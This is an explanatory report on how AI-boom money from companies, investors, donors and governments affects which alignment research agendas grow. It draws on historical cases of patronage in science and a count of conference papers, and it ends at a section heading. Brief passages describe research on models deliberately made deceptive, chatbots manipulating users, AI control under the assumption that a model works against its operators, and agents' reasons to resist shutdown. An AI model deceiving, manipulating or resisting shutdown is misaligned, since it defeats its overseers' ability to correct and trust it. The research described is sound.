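# How money from the AI boom affects which alignment research survives

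## What is alignment research, and who pays for it?

Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. The field exists because people struggle to specify what they want in a form that a machine can follow exactly, and because a system that behaves well in every case its developers check may still behave badly in others. It overlaps with "AI safety", a broader term that also includes misuse, security and some policy work. Few funders separate the two, so most funding figures cover AI safety as a whole.

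AI companies, investors, wealthy donors and governments pay for most alignment research. The first three have more to spend when people expect a great deal from AI. Historians of science have long asked whether funders change what researchers study or only how much research they do. Alignment research is an unusual case because much of its money comes from the success of the technology whose failures it studies.

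### The main agendas

A research agenda is a line of research with its own problem, methods and people. The largest by staff is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, and the developer fits a second model to predict which answer people prefer. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will like. A typical project tests whether a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings also learns to manipulate those users. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on this and similar ways of adjusting a model's output. The estimate is rough because these people work in the same company teams that turn a raw model into a product.

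Ratings stop helping once the raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. In a typical experiment, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a less knowledgeable judge, and researchers measure whether the judge picks the correct answer more often than without the debate.

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. One project might trace the internal steps through which a model chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. Some researchers want to reverse-engineer the whole network. Others settle for lighter tools, such as a probe that reads one signal inside the model to detect a hidden goal. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists this lighter work under "pragmatic interpretability".

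Safety evaluations test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* includes tests of whether a model can carry out long tasks alone, whether it has knowledge that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether it can recognize its own situation, for example by telling a test from real use.

Model organisms are AI models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice are model organisms. In one line of experiments, researchers train a model on a single narrow kind of bad behaviour and then ask it about unrelated matters, where it sometimes also becomes deceptive or gives harmful advice. Researchers in the related field of AI control assume that a model may already be working against its operators and look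 for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. For example, they might have a weaker, trusted model screen every action of a stronger one.

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what goals, agency and correct reasoning are, mostly independent of current models. One standard problem, which appears in the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, is that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal afterwards. In a typical project, researchers try to formally describe an agent that pursues a goal and still lets people correct it.

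These agendas need different resources. Agent foundations mainly needs money for salaries. Control and interpretability also need computing time, and the most informative experiments require access to a company's newest models. The agendas also differ in commercial value. RLHF earns money directly because it makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, while a theorem about shutdown has no obvious buyer. Commercial and charitable funders could therefore choose to support different agendas.

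### Four sources of money

AI companies pay for their alignment researchers' salaries and computing time with money from customers and investors. In 2025 they relied heavily on investors. OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, according to accounts from press reports cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. For Anthropic, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, uses projections of $4.5 billion in revenue and about $9.7 billion in expenses. Investors covered the shortfall at both companies because they expected later profits.

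Anthropic has since come to rely more on sales for its funding. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share-listing documents, reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026 and $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had raised. But the same documents show commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, which the company can pay for only if sales keep growing fast, so it still depends partly on expected growth.

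A boom also makes alignment research more expensive inside a company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a laboratory divides its computing power among capability research (work to make models more able), safety research and customers. Extra computing for safety has to come from one of the other two. When customers are waiting for the same chips, each hour of chip time used for a safety experiment costs more in lost sales. High expectations can therefore increase both the budget for alignment research and the cost of doing it.

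Venture capital, the second source, is money that investors put into young companies in the hope of selling their shares for more. The AI boom affects this source through company valuations, which move much faster than revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in December 2025 to nearly a trillion dollars six months later. Some of this capital reaches alignment research through the big developers' safety teams, and some goes to start-ups that hope to sell safety tools or tests. Halcyon Futures makes grants and also invests in new safety and security organisations, in amounts that can reach $5 million or more. It reports 30 launches and $500 million of follow-on funding across its fields.

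Donors depend on share prices, because most large technology fortunes consist of shares. The clearest example is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose main asset is a large stake in OpenAI. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) ties a possible $40 billion a year of further giving to two stock-market listings. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who made their fortunes at Skype and Facebook, now also have much of their wealth tied to AI. Chen founded the grant platform Manifund and knows the donors' world, but is guessing about their private portfolios.

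Donors who think powerful AI is close also have more reason to give now. That motive could outlast a fall in share prices, but they might no longer have the money to give.

Governments are the funders least directly tied to the AI boom. Tax revenue hardly moves with the price of AI shares, but the boom can still affect government funding by drawing political attention, since officials find money for AI research when they come to see AI as a matter of security or national advantage. In the United States, two federal research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million over one year for work on interpretability, control and related subjects. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business,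 so even a government programme can depend partly on money from the boom.

### The outside funders in figures

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026, is the best running tally of outside money. Its largest entries are below, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grant-maker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 |
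| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund of more than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's fund, which Moskovitz joined in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant round for several donors, new in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
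| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |

The rows add up to about $560 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but this apparent tripling is uncertain. The figures are estimates from limited public information, and some dollars are counted twice because one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, by far the largest figure, is what it is allocating to catastrophic risks of all kinds, and it follows rapid growth that had its own causes. The OpenAI Foundation had still not published its list of grants in this area by November. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum that also covers causes such as animal welfare.

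Much of this money goes to policy work, training courses and security rather than alignment research. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, but it does not give a separate figure for the technical part. Even with these caveats, funding is rising steeply, and most of it comes from one source. Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly three quarters of the 2025 total and more than half of the 2026 one, and Moskovitz's money also supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. If one donor changed their mind, it could affect a small research agenda more than a shift in the whole market would.

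Funds differ in their ties to the AI industry. Astralis accepts no donations from major AI companies or their employees, though its donors' wealth may still rise and fall with the wider technology market.

### What companies spend

AI companies probably spend more on alignment research than any of these funders except Coefficient Giving, but nobody outside the companies can give a firm figure. Epoch AI divides company spending into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety. The companies have released only partial information.

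The most useful partial evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which the company presented as a way for the public to follow progress inside AI laboratories. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is a small sample, covering one week at one company. Anthropic also cautioned, according to the Chinese news outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure the company's total safety effort.

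Epoch AI's breakdown includes $4.1 billion for training Anthropic's models. Six per cent of that is about $250 million, more than any outside funder except Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. This estimate mixes figures from different years and leaves out salaries, so it is useful only as an order of magnitude. Still, it suggests that a small share of one company's budget can exceed what most philanthropic funders give.

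Headcounts point the same way. Arb Research looked at five large developers and estimated that safety staff made up less than 5% of the workforce at the most committed of them and less than 1% at the least committed. Publications are a third measure, but they are harder to interpret. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports a marked fall in the safety share of Anthropic's publications, but concedes that the safety share of its research may not have changed, because the product side of the company may simply be publishing more.

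All three measures depend on what counts as alignment research, which is hard to define. Work on RLHF makes a model safer and also easier to sell, and Meta describes safety as integrated into its capabilities research. Even someone with full access to a company's accounts would have to decide which salaries to count as alignment spending.

### Hype as expectation

In this report, "capabilities hype" means strong public and investor expectations of what AI will do and earn. In everyday speech "hype" implies exaggeration, but the term here also covers expectations that prove right, because they attract money in the same way as mistaken ones.

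The distinction matters because recent forecasts of AI progress don't show the inflated expectations usual in a bubble. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most were too low. Superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers at the end of 2024, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize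 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow.

Company leaders, whom critics most often accuse of hype, were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they promised within six months arrived in six to 18 months.

The pattern has exceptions. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Errors are also smaller over shorter periods. When Epoch AI checked a survey of predictions for 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although forecasters were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill.

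Boom-linked money, meaning company budgets, venture capital and gifts from technology fortunes, has been based on a realistic view of what AI can do. Investors could still withdraw, because share prices depend on expected profits, and competition can reduce those profits even if the technology works better than anyone predicted.

### Survival and share

An agenda survives if people still get paid to work on it and still publish. It can survive, and even grow, while its share of the field shrinks. Suppose that 20 of a field's 200 researchers work on one agenda, and some years later 30 of 1,500 do. The agenda has grown by half, but its share has dropped from 10% to 2%.

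Some research agendas can also survive on little money. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, awarded eight grants totaling $132,000 in its first round. Sums like that can sustain a theoretical agenda for years while companies ignore it. They would not pay for one serious experiment on a frontier model, so an agenda that depends on large-scale computing needs much more money to continue.

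Money from the AI boom may affect which agendas survive, or only how fast the whole field grows. If it affects only the field's growth, agendas should expand roughly together in good years and contract roughly together in bad ones. If it also affects which survive, agendas that suit the funders with the fastest-growing wealth should grow faster than the others, some of which should lose their last paid researchers. The mix of published work has shifted since 2020, but funding may not be the reason. Interpretability might have grown because it produced results, or because today's models gave its researchers something to experiment on. Agent foundations might have stayed small because its problems are very hard and few people have the training to attempt them. Separating the effect of money from these other causes requires cases in which an agenda's funding changed while its results did not,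 or its results changed while its funding held steady.

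## How do patrons change what scientists study?

Patrons, the people and organizations that pay for research, can change the mix of work in a field through redirection, in which researchers switch topics to get money. They can also change it through selection, in which some groups get money to hire and others do not. After a few years the funded work makes up more of the field, even though no researcher has changed their views.

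Critics of industry funding usually worry about redirection, because it involves a scientist giving something up. Selection, in which patrons fund researchers who already study what the patrons want studied, is harder to notice. The field can end up with the mix of research its patrons prefer even if money never influences any researcher's choice of problem.

### Military money and American physics

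Historians have argued for decades about how patrons affected what American physicists studied after the Second World War. According to Kevles's *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), by the late 1940s the United States government was spending about $1 billion a year on research and development, mostly through the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Korean War pushed the figure permanently higher. Kaiser's Massachusetts Institute of Technology lecture course, *Physics in the 20th Century* (2020), puts the military's share of funding for academic physics research at 96% in 1949 and 98% in 1954. No single patron of alignment research, not even Coefficient Giving, dominates the field to that extent.

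Kaiser's percentages come from the historian Paul Forman, who argued in *Behind quantum electronics* (1987) that this money turned physics towards its patron's needs. In his account, physicists believed they were using the armed services to pay for basic research, but the services were using them. Physicists came to value devices and the precise control of matter and radiation, and gave less attention to understanding nature for its own sake.

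Forman's main case is the field that produced the maser, a microwave device that preceded the laser. Charles Townes, who led its invention at Columbia University, worked in a laboratory funded by the armed services and chaired a Navy committee on very short radio waves. The Office of Naval Research later asked him to organise a conference on the technological uses of such work, and the organisers put "quantum electronics" in its title. But Townes himself wanted shorter waves to study the structure of molecules, so nobody had to persuade him to change subjects.

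Kevles rejects the idea that military money distorted physics. He points out that physics flourished under military patronage and spread in several directions. Quantum electronics and microelectronics had direct military uses, but particle physics, which had far fewer, grew as well. In his view, physicists kept their own aims and the military paid for many of them. He also doubts that there was ever a "true" physics for money to draw people away from. Physicists also influenced the government, gaining access to the White House through a new Science Advisory Committee in 1951 and helping to speed up the missile programme. Even so, Kevles concludes that physics became part of the national-security research network across many areas, which is close to what Forman says.

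There is evidence for both historians. Physics Today reports that half of the Office of Naval Research's research budget went to nonmilitary work, mostly at universities, which fits Kevles's view. It also describes research by the historian Benjamin Wilson that fits Forman's view better. In the early 1960s the government hoped to shoot down enemy missiles with lasers, and physicists who worked on that problem founded nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light behaves in matter. They moved easily between secret work for defence contractors and open work at universities. We therefore learn little about where a research problem came from by knowing that its budget was marked "nonmilitary".

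Physicists at the time knew how closely their field was connected to national security. *Physics, physicists, and security* (Phelps and Pollard, 1956) said that for 15 years a large part of American physics, and of physicists' working hours, had related to it in some way.

The two historians disagree mostly about what would have happened otherwise. To show that military money distorted physics, Forman would need to know what physicists would have studied with the same money from a different patron, which nobody can observe. The word "distorting" also implies blame, and historians still argue sharply over it, according to the online magazine Berfrois. There is much better support for the weaker claim that the branches of physics that served the military grew quickly, and that some of them would have grown more slowly or started later without its money. This could be true even if no physicist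 gave up an aim, so it fits selection at least as well as redirection.

### Patrons who start fields and patrons who leave gaps

A patron with much less money can have a large effect on work that no existing department regards as its own. Robert Kohler's *Partners in Science* (1991) traces how the Rockefeller Foundation did this for molecular biology. Warren Weaver, a mathematician, took charge of the foundation's natural science programme in 1932 and decided to bring the methods of physics and chemistry into biology. He and his staff visited laboratories, got to know the scientists and discussed their plans with them before they formally applied. Weaver called this work "molecular biology" in 1938, well before most of the people doing it would have called themselves molecular biologists.

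With some grants, Weaver selected scientists who were already doing what he wanted. In Sweden, Theodor Svedberg was spinning proteins in a high-speed centrifuge to measure their size, and in Leeds, William Astbury was using X-rays to study the structure of wool. Linus Pauling is a better example of redirection. He had made his name with the structure of crystals and simple molecules, but Weaver made it clear that the foundation cared about biology. By the mid-1930s Pauling was working on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Kohler describes the relationship as a partnership, and Pauling's later success with proteins makes it hard to call the change a loss.

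Rockefeller's fortune came from oil, but Weaver's programme did nothing for the oil business. The source of a patron's wealth determines how much there is to give, but the beliefs of the people who run the programme can matter more in deciding where the money goes.

A patron that funds the research it needs can leave other parts of a field neglected. In *Science on a Mission* (2021), Naomi Oreskes describes American oceanography laboratories that depended largely on Navy money during the Cold War. The Navy needed to hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones, so it paid for research on how sound travels through water, on deep currents and on the shape of the sea floor. Oceanographers learned an enormous amount about the physical ocean but much less about the ocean as a habitat, because few marine biologists had anything the Navy needed.

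In the 1990s, oceanographers who had spent their careers on underwater sound proposed to measure global warming by sending loud, low-frequency signals across the Pacific, since sound travels faster in warmer water. When members of the public asked whether the noise would harm whales, the scientists could not give a good answer, because hardly anyone had studied the question. Oreskes has strong evidence of what the Navy wanted and what the laboratories produced, but weaker evidence of what scientists would have studied without the Navy, since there might have been less oceanography of every kind.

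Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored although people outside the research establishment have identified it as worth doing. *Undone Science*, by Scott Frickel and colleagues (2010), includes the case of families who live beside petrochemical plants. Residents worry about short bursts of pollution and collect their own air samples in plastic buckets when the smell is bad. Regulators' standards rest on averages over much longer periods, so official monitoring produces little information about the bursts.

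The term covers only research that somebody has asked for. Without that condition, it would cover the many questions that every field leaves unstudied, which are almost all the possible ones. Even when somebody has asked for the research, a gap doesn't prove a patron's influence, because researchers may avoid a question that nobody knows how to begin on. To apply the idea to alignment research, one would look for problems that experienced researchers have publicly called important and tractable, that few people work on, and that offer the main patrons little.

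### The price of a change of topic

Patrons can work mostly through redirection only if researchers are fairly willing to change topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated this willingness using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Most NIH money goes through open competitions, where scientists propose their own topics, but the agency also issues calls that set money aside for a particular topic. If scientists could change topic at no cost, they would move to whichever competition offered the best expected award until the extra competitors removed the advantage. A lasting premium on calls that demand a change of direction therefore gives an idea of what the change costs.

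Myers needed a measure of distance between topics. An algorithm compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier publications and gave the pair a similarity score:

Similarity(a, b) = Σ (weight of topic j in a) × (weight of topic j in b)

A topic gets a high weight when a text uses it often and few other texts use it at all, so two texts score highly when they share rare subjects. Myers then looked at who applied to what. The data contain roughly 140,000 potential applicants and 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and in an average pairing the scientist had about one chance in 1,800 of applying. In simplified form, the model is:

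Chance of applying = F(similarity) + G(money on offer) + δ × (expected rivals) + other features of the call

Myers included a term for rivals because a large sum attracts competitors, who make the call less appealing. Nobody can observe how many rivals a scientist expected, so Myers predicted the number from how closely everyone else's work matched the call. Comparing F with G then shows how much extra money makes up for a given loss of similarity.

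Getting scientists to change direction takes a lot of money. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprints the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, in which moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small step. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Moving that person's next project from a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys to a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would take about a fourfold increase in funds. In the versions of the model that measure both influences in standard deviations, similarity to past work affected the decision to apply about three to nine times as strongly as money did. The effect of similarity is concentrated among the closest matches, and being in the top percentile had roughly 100 times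 the effect of being at the 80th, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

Some of that price may be specific to the calls. NIH staff told Myers that they often use calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio. Scientists tend to avoid these areas, so part of the premium may compensate for an unpopular subject. Congress also presses for research on particular diseases, sometimes in areas with good scientific opportunities, which could make a call more attractive than its distance from a scientist's current work suggests. Medical research also uses expensive equipment, and single items often cost more than $100,000. An alignment researcher who moves from one kind of experiment on language models to another keeps the same computers and most of the same skills, so they should need less money to switch, but a mathematician who leaves agent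 foundations for such experiments has to learn many new skills.

Myers also finds that targeted funding may be worthwhile despite high switching costs, because the scientists who apply may be productive enough to more than cover the extra expense. But most of these applicants were already close to the topic, so even a call designed to redirect researchers works largely by selecting them.

Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, examined 21 targeted funding calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. They measured how similar each scientist's publications before and after a call were to its text, and compared winners with unsuccessful applicants and with similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants did, but winners moved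 no faster than unsuccessful applicants.

If the grant itself caused the change, winners should have moved further than unsuccessful applicants. Mancuso and Broström had expected that people might change while writing an application, because they read about the topic, form ideas and find collaborators, and may then carry on with other money or on a smaller scale. Alternatively, some applicants may have already begun to move and applied for that reason. Matching applicants with non-applicants reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because nobody can match scientists on unpublished plans.

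Either way, the result suggests that a patron may influence people it never pays. A comparison of funded with unfunded alignment researchers would miss that influence if both groups had adjusted their topics to the same donor's priorities.

### How selection works without corruption

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows how industry can shift the conclusions of a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. Its case study is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Because irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, many doctors assumed these drugs would prevent the attacks. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test this. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

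Drug companies paid Morganroth and Winkle. They chose Morganroth for opinions he already held, so their money did not change his views. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept their funding published a great deal, and some later wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Counting heartbeats became the normal method even among cardiologists who had no industry money. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths reported that the drugs were killing patients. Estimates of the total number of deaths range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

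A sceptic could say that the money must have swayed these researchers without their noticing. Holman and Bruner therefore built a computer simulation in which it cannot. It works as follows:

1. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, but the researchers do not know this.
2. In each round, every researcher runs trials of whichever option they currently think is better, usually between 50 and 100 of them. They then update their beliefs by the rules of probability, using their own results and those of their contacts.
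3. Researchers measure success in different ways. Each has a personal success rate for each option, which the program draws at random from a bell curve around the true rate, so some honest methods make the drug look better than it is.
4. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. A newcomer takes over that place and copies the method of an existing researcher. The chance of copying a particular person equals that person's share of all the trials that the others run.
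5. Industry funds anyone whose method puts the drug's success rate more than three percentage points above the true one. The money pays for 20 or 100 extra trials a round.

In the simulations, industry money lets some researchers run more trials without changing anyone's beliefs or method. Suppose the 19 researchers who remain after a departure each run 75 trials. Each then has about a 5% chance of training the newcomer. If industry funds 100 extra trials for a researcher whose method makes the drug look better, that researcher's chance rises to about 11%, and the method spreads over many departures. Industry funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and larger sums made it less likely still. The effect disappeared when all the researchers used the same method, because industry then had no methods to choose between.

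An independent public funder can make matters worse if it rewards the most productive researchers, because it then gives more money to people whom industry has already made productive. The community did much better when the funder didn't count industry-funded trials toward productivity.

The simulation assumes that the company knows in advance how each researcher's method will perform, a weakness that Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) point out in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*. In their version, which has 100 scientists, the company has to work out whom to fund from the results it gets, and it makes half of its choices at random to learn more. The company could still pull the community away from the truth, and more easily when methods varied more. A second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the effect. They also cite large reviews of medical trials,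 which find that industry-funded studies favour their sponsors more often, although their methods score at least as well on standard quality checks. Selection would produce that pattern, but so would other causes, such as companies not publishing bad results.

Industry has less room to influence research when scientists use a narrower range of methods. In *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, Beyermann argues that drug approval rules therefore offer some protection, because they limit which methods count.

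Holman and Bruner's model concerns what a field concludes, while the question for alignment research is mostly what the field studies. The mechanism still applies if "agenda the patron likes" replaces "method that flatters the drug". As in step 4, groups with more money train more of the newcomers, who tend to continue in the line of work they learned. The consequences need not be as bad, because a field can study a lopsided mix of topics and still reach correct conclusions about each of them. A drug company profits from a false belief about its drug, at least for a while, whereas an AI company or donor that pays for interpretability may sincerely want to know what is happening inside a model.

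Selection by patrons can have a strong effect even when nobody loses funding. Suppose two equally good agendas have 100 researchers each. Patrons prefer one, so it grows by 60% a year while the other grows by 10%.

| Year | Faster agenda | Slower agenda | Slower agenda's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 160 | 110 | 41% |
| 3 | 410 | 133 | 25% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 161 | 13% |

After five years, the faster agenda has about 87% of the researchers and the slower one about 13%, even though the slower one has grown by about 61%. A researcher in the slower agenda would have seen it gain people every year. A newcomer would see a fringe subject, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that experts had tried it and lost interest.

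The same arithmetic shows why comparing the agendas' shares of researchers cannot separate selection from redirection. If one in 20 of the slower agenda's researchers also switched to the faster one every year, the split after five years would be about 90% to 10%, hardly different from the split without switching. Finding the switchers requires following individual researchers to see whether their topics changed.

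### How promises raise money and then bind

The growth rates in that example depend on what patrons expect from each agenda, and researchers help to create those expectations, a process studied in the sociology of expectations. Harro van Lente, who developed much of this field in the 1990s, described a cycle in which promises turn into obligations. A group of researchers says that a technology will do something valuable. Other people repeat the promise until it becomes a common assumption, and a patron sets up a programme to fulfil it. The programme's planners base its targets and deadlines on the promise. Researchers who accept the money must then meet them, including many who never made the promise.

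Van Lente and Arie Rip studied membrane technology in the Netherlands. Chemists and engineers had worked for years on filters for different purposes, such as desalination and medicine. They became a field that the government could fund when they came under a single name and shared a promise of better industrial separation. The funding programme then gave other researchers a reason to use the name if their work fitted it.

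*The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup et al., 2006) brings together many cases in which expectations about the future attract money and allies and shape how work is divided. Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chip companies began to plan around the prediction, partly because each assumed that its competitors would, and their spending helped make it true.

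Promises can therefore affect both which agendas grow and what their researchers work on. An agenda with an attractive promise gets money to grow. Agendas whose researchers can't say what they will deliver, or by when, are at a disadvantage before anyone has judged their quality. Once funded, researchers have to work on what they promised, even if they find something more interesting. A group that raised money to build a lie detector for AI models would find it awkward to report after two years that the idea of a model "lying" was confused and that the next step was philosophical work.

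Most of this evidence comes from case studies, often of technologies that were promoted with highly publicized promises, so it is hard to know how many fields grew without one. The theory does not imply that promises are usually false, and the recent record of AI forecasts suggests that they are not. But a promise can come true partly because it attracted enough money and talent, so its later success does not show that it was the best choice when patrons first acted on it.

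### What else could explain a change

Money usually arrives together with other reasons for a field to grow. There are three main rivals to an explanation from funding.

A research agenda can grow because it gets better results, since researchers like to join work that succeeds and patrons like to pay for it. Even political money can follow scientific promise. Myers cites research by Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat that found more lobbying for research on a disease when the disease did more harm and when scientific opportunities were better. If results drive an agenda's growth, they should come before the money, and patrons should leave after a run of failures. Researchers who don't need the patron, such as professors with secure salaries, should also join. If the agenda grows mainly inside organisations funded by a single patron, and keeps growing after disappointing results, funding is the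 more likely cause.

A research agenda can grow because a new instrument or material makes an old question answerable. Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen studied the terms that appear in publications and found that biomedical researchers as a group move towards areas where opportunities are growing. But a new tool, such as a capable language model, should help every agenda that can use it. Suppose that two agendas need the same models and similar computing power, but only one suits the patrons. Feasibility explains much of the growth if both agendas grow, but not if only the favoured one does. Companies complicate this comparison because they can supply both money and access to models, a problem that also affects studies of industry's influence on AI papers.

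If a research agenda stays small because too few people are qualified to work on it, we would expect funded posts to stay empty or grant-makers to receive too few good applications. If money is the limit, we would expect capable applicants to be turned away. This distinction weakens over longer periods because patrons also pay for training, so a shortage of trained people today can result from a patron's choice ten years ago. After the Soviet launch of Sputnik persuaded the American government to spend more on scientists, the number of physics doctorates awarded by American universities rose from about 500 in 1960 to about 1,600 in 1970.

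What scientists study can also change without new money or new tools. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that after leading scientists died unexpectedly, researchers from neighbouring fields moved into their areas. The newcomers seem to have stayed out while a dominant figure was alive. The same effect could occur in a small alignment research agenda with a few well-known people at its centre.

The most useful evidence comes from changes in funding that have nothing to do with the research. A donor may go bankrupt, or a company may reorganise for commercial reasons. When earlier AI booms ended, good and bad projects alike lost funding. If an agenda shrinks after such an event, it probably depended on the money. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one is almost as useful for showing how the grant affected their careers, although the Swedish result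 means that the comparison also needs a third group, of similar people who never applied.

Statistical adjustment for the quality of results can hide the effect of funding on which research agendas grow. Suppose a donor funds an untested agenda, and the money pays for experiments whose striking results attract hundreds of researchers. An analyst who compares agendas with equally good results will find that funding made little difference, because funding attracted researchers by producing those results. The comparison also leaves out equally promising agendas that never received money for experiments and so have no results.

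## How has the mix of alignment research changed since 2020?

If funders favour some agendas over others, the mix of published work should shift as their money arrives. It has shifted a great deal since 2020. Most safety papers at the main AI conferences used to be about understanding how models work, but most are now about attacking models or restricting what they do. Agent foundations has fallen from about one in six safety papers to fewer than one in a hundred, although its researchers publish roughly as many papers at these conferences as before.

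### A count of papers at ten conferences

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) sorted 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing and three cover AI ethics. They mainly wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and none of the safety papers they found names Black communities. To answer that question, they first had to establish what safety researchers work on.

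They counted a paper as safety research if its main subject was aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. This definition comes from the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies and from the field's own research agendas. They then used language models to sort the papers:

1. A cheap model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: safety, ethics, the reliability of narrower systems, or everything else. Its instructions were to keep a paper as safety or ethics when in doubt. This produced 3,172 candidates for safety.
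2. A second version of the model read the candidates with a much longer set of instructions, including worked examples of borderline cases. It rated how central safety was to each paper, and the researchers dropped those where safety was only a side note. That left 2,182.
3. In the same reading, the model gave each paper a main topic from a list of 19, which the researchers arranged in seven groups.

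To check the labels, they ran samples through a model from a different developer. Two models can often agree by luck when most papers get the same label, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Decision | Agreement | κ |
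|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop the paper at the first reading | 98% | 0.89 |
| Is safety or ethics central enough to count? | 85% | 0.46 |
| Which group of topics does it belong to? | 85% | 0.83 |

The models agreed equally often on the last two decisions, but kappa is much lower for the first of them because about three quarters of candidates pass that test, so more agreement is expected by chance. The number of safety papers is therefore less certain than their split among topics.

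One of the researchers also read 131 cases in which the two models disagreed, and agreed with the study's original label in 73% of them. Those cases did not include disagreements about topic, so the second model is the only check on the mix of agendas. Nobody looked for mistakes that both models made.

### Shares and counts

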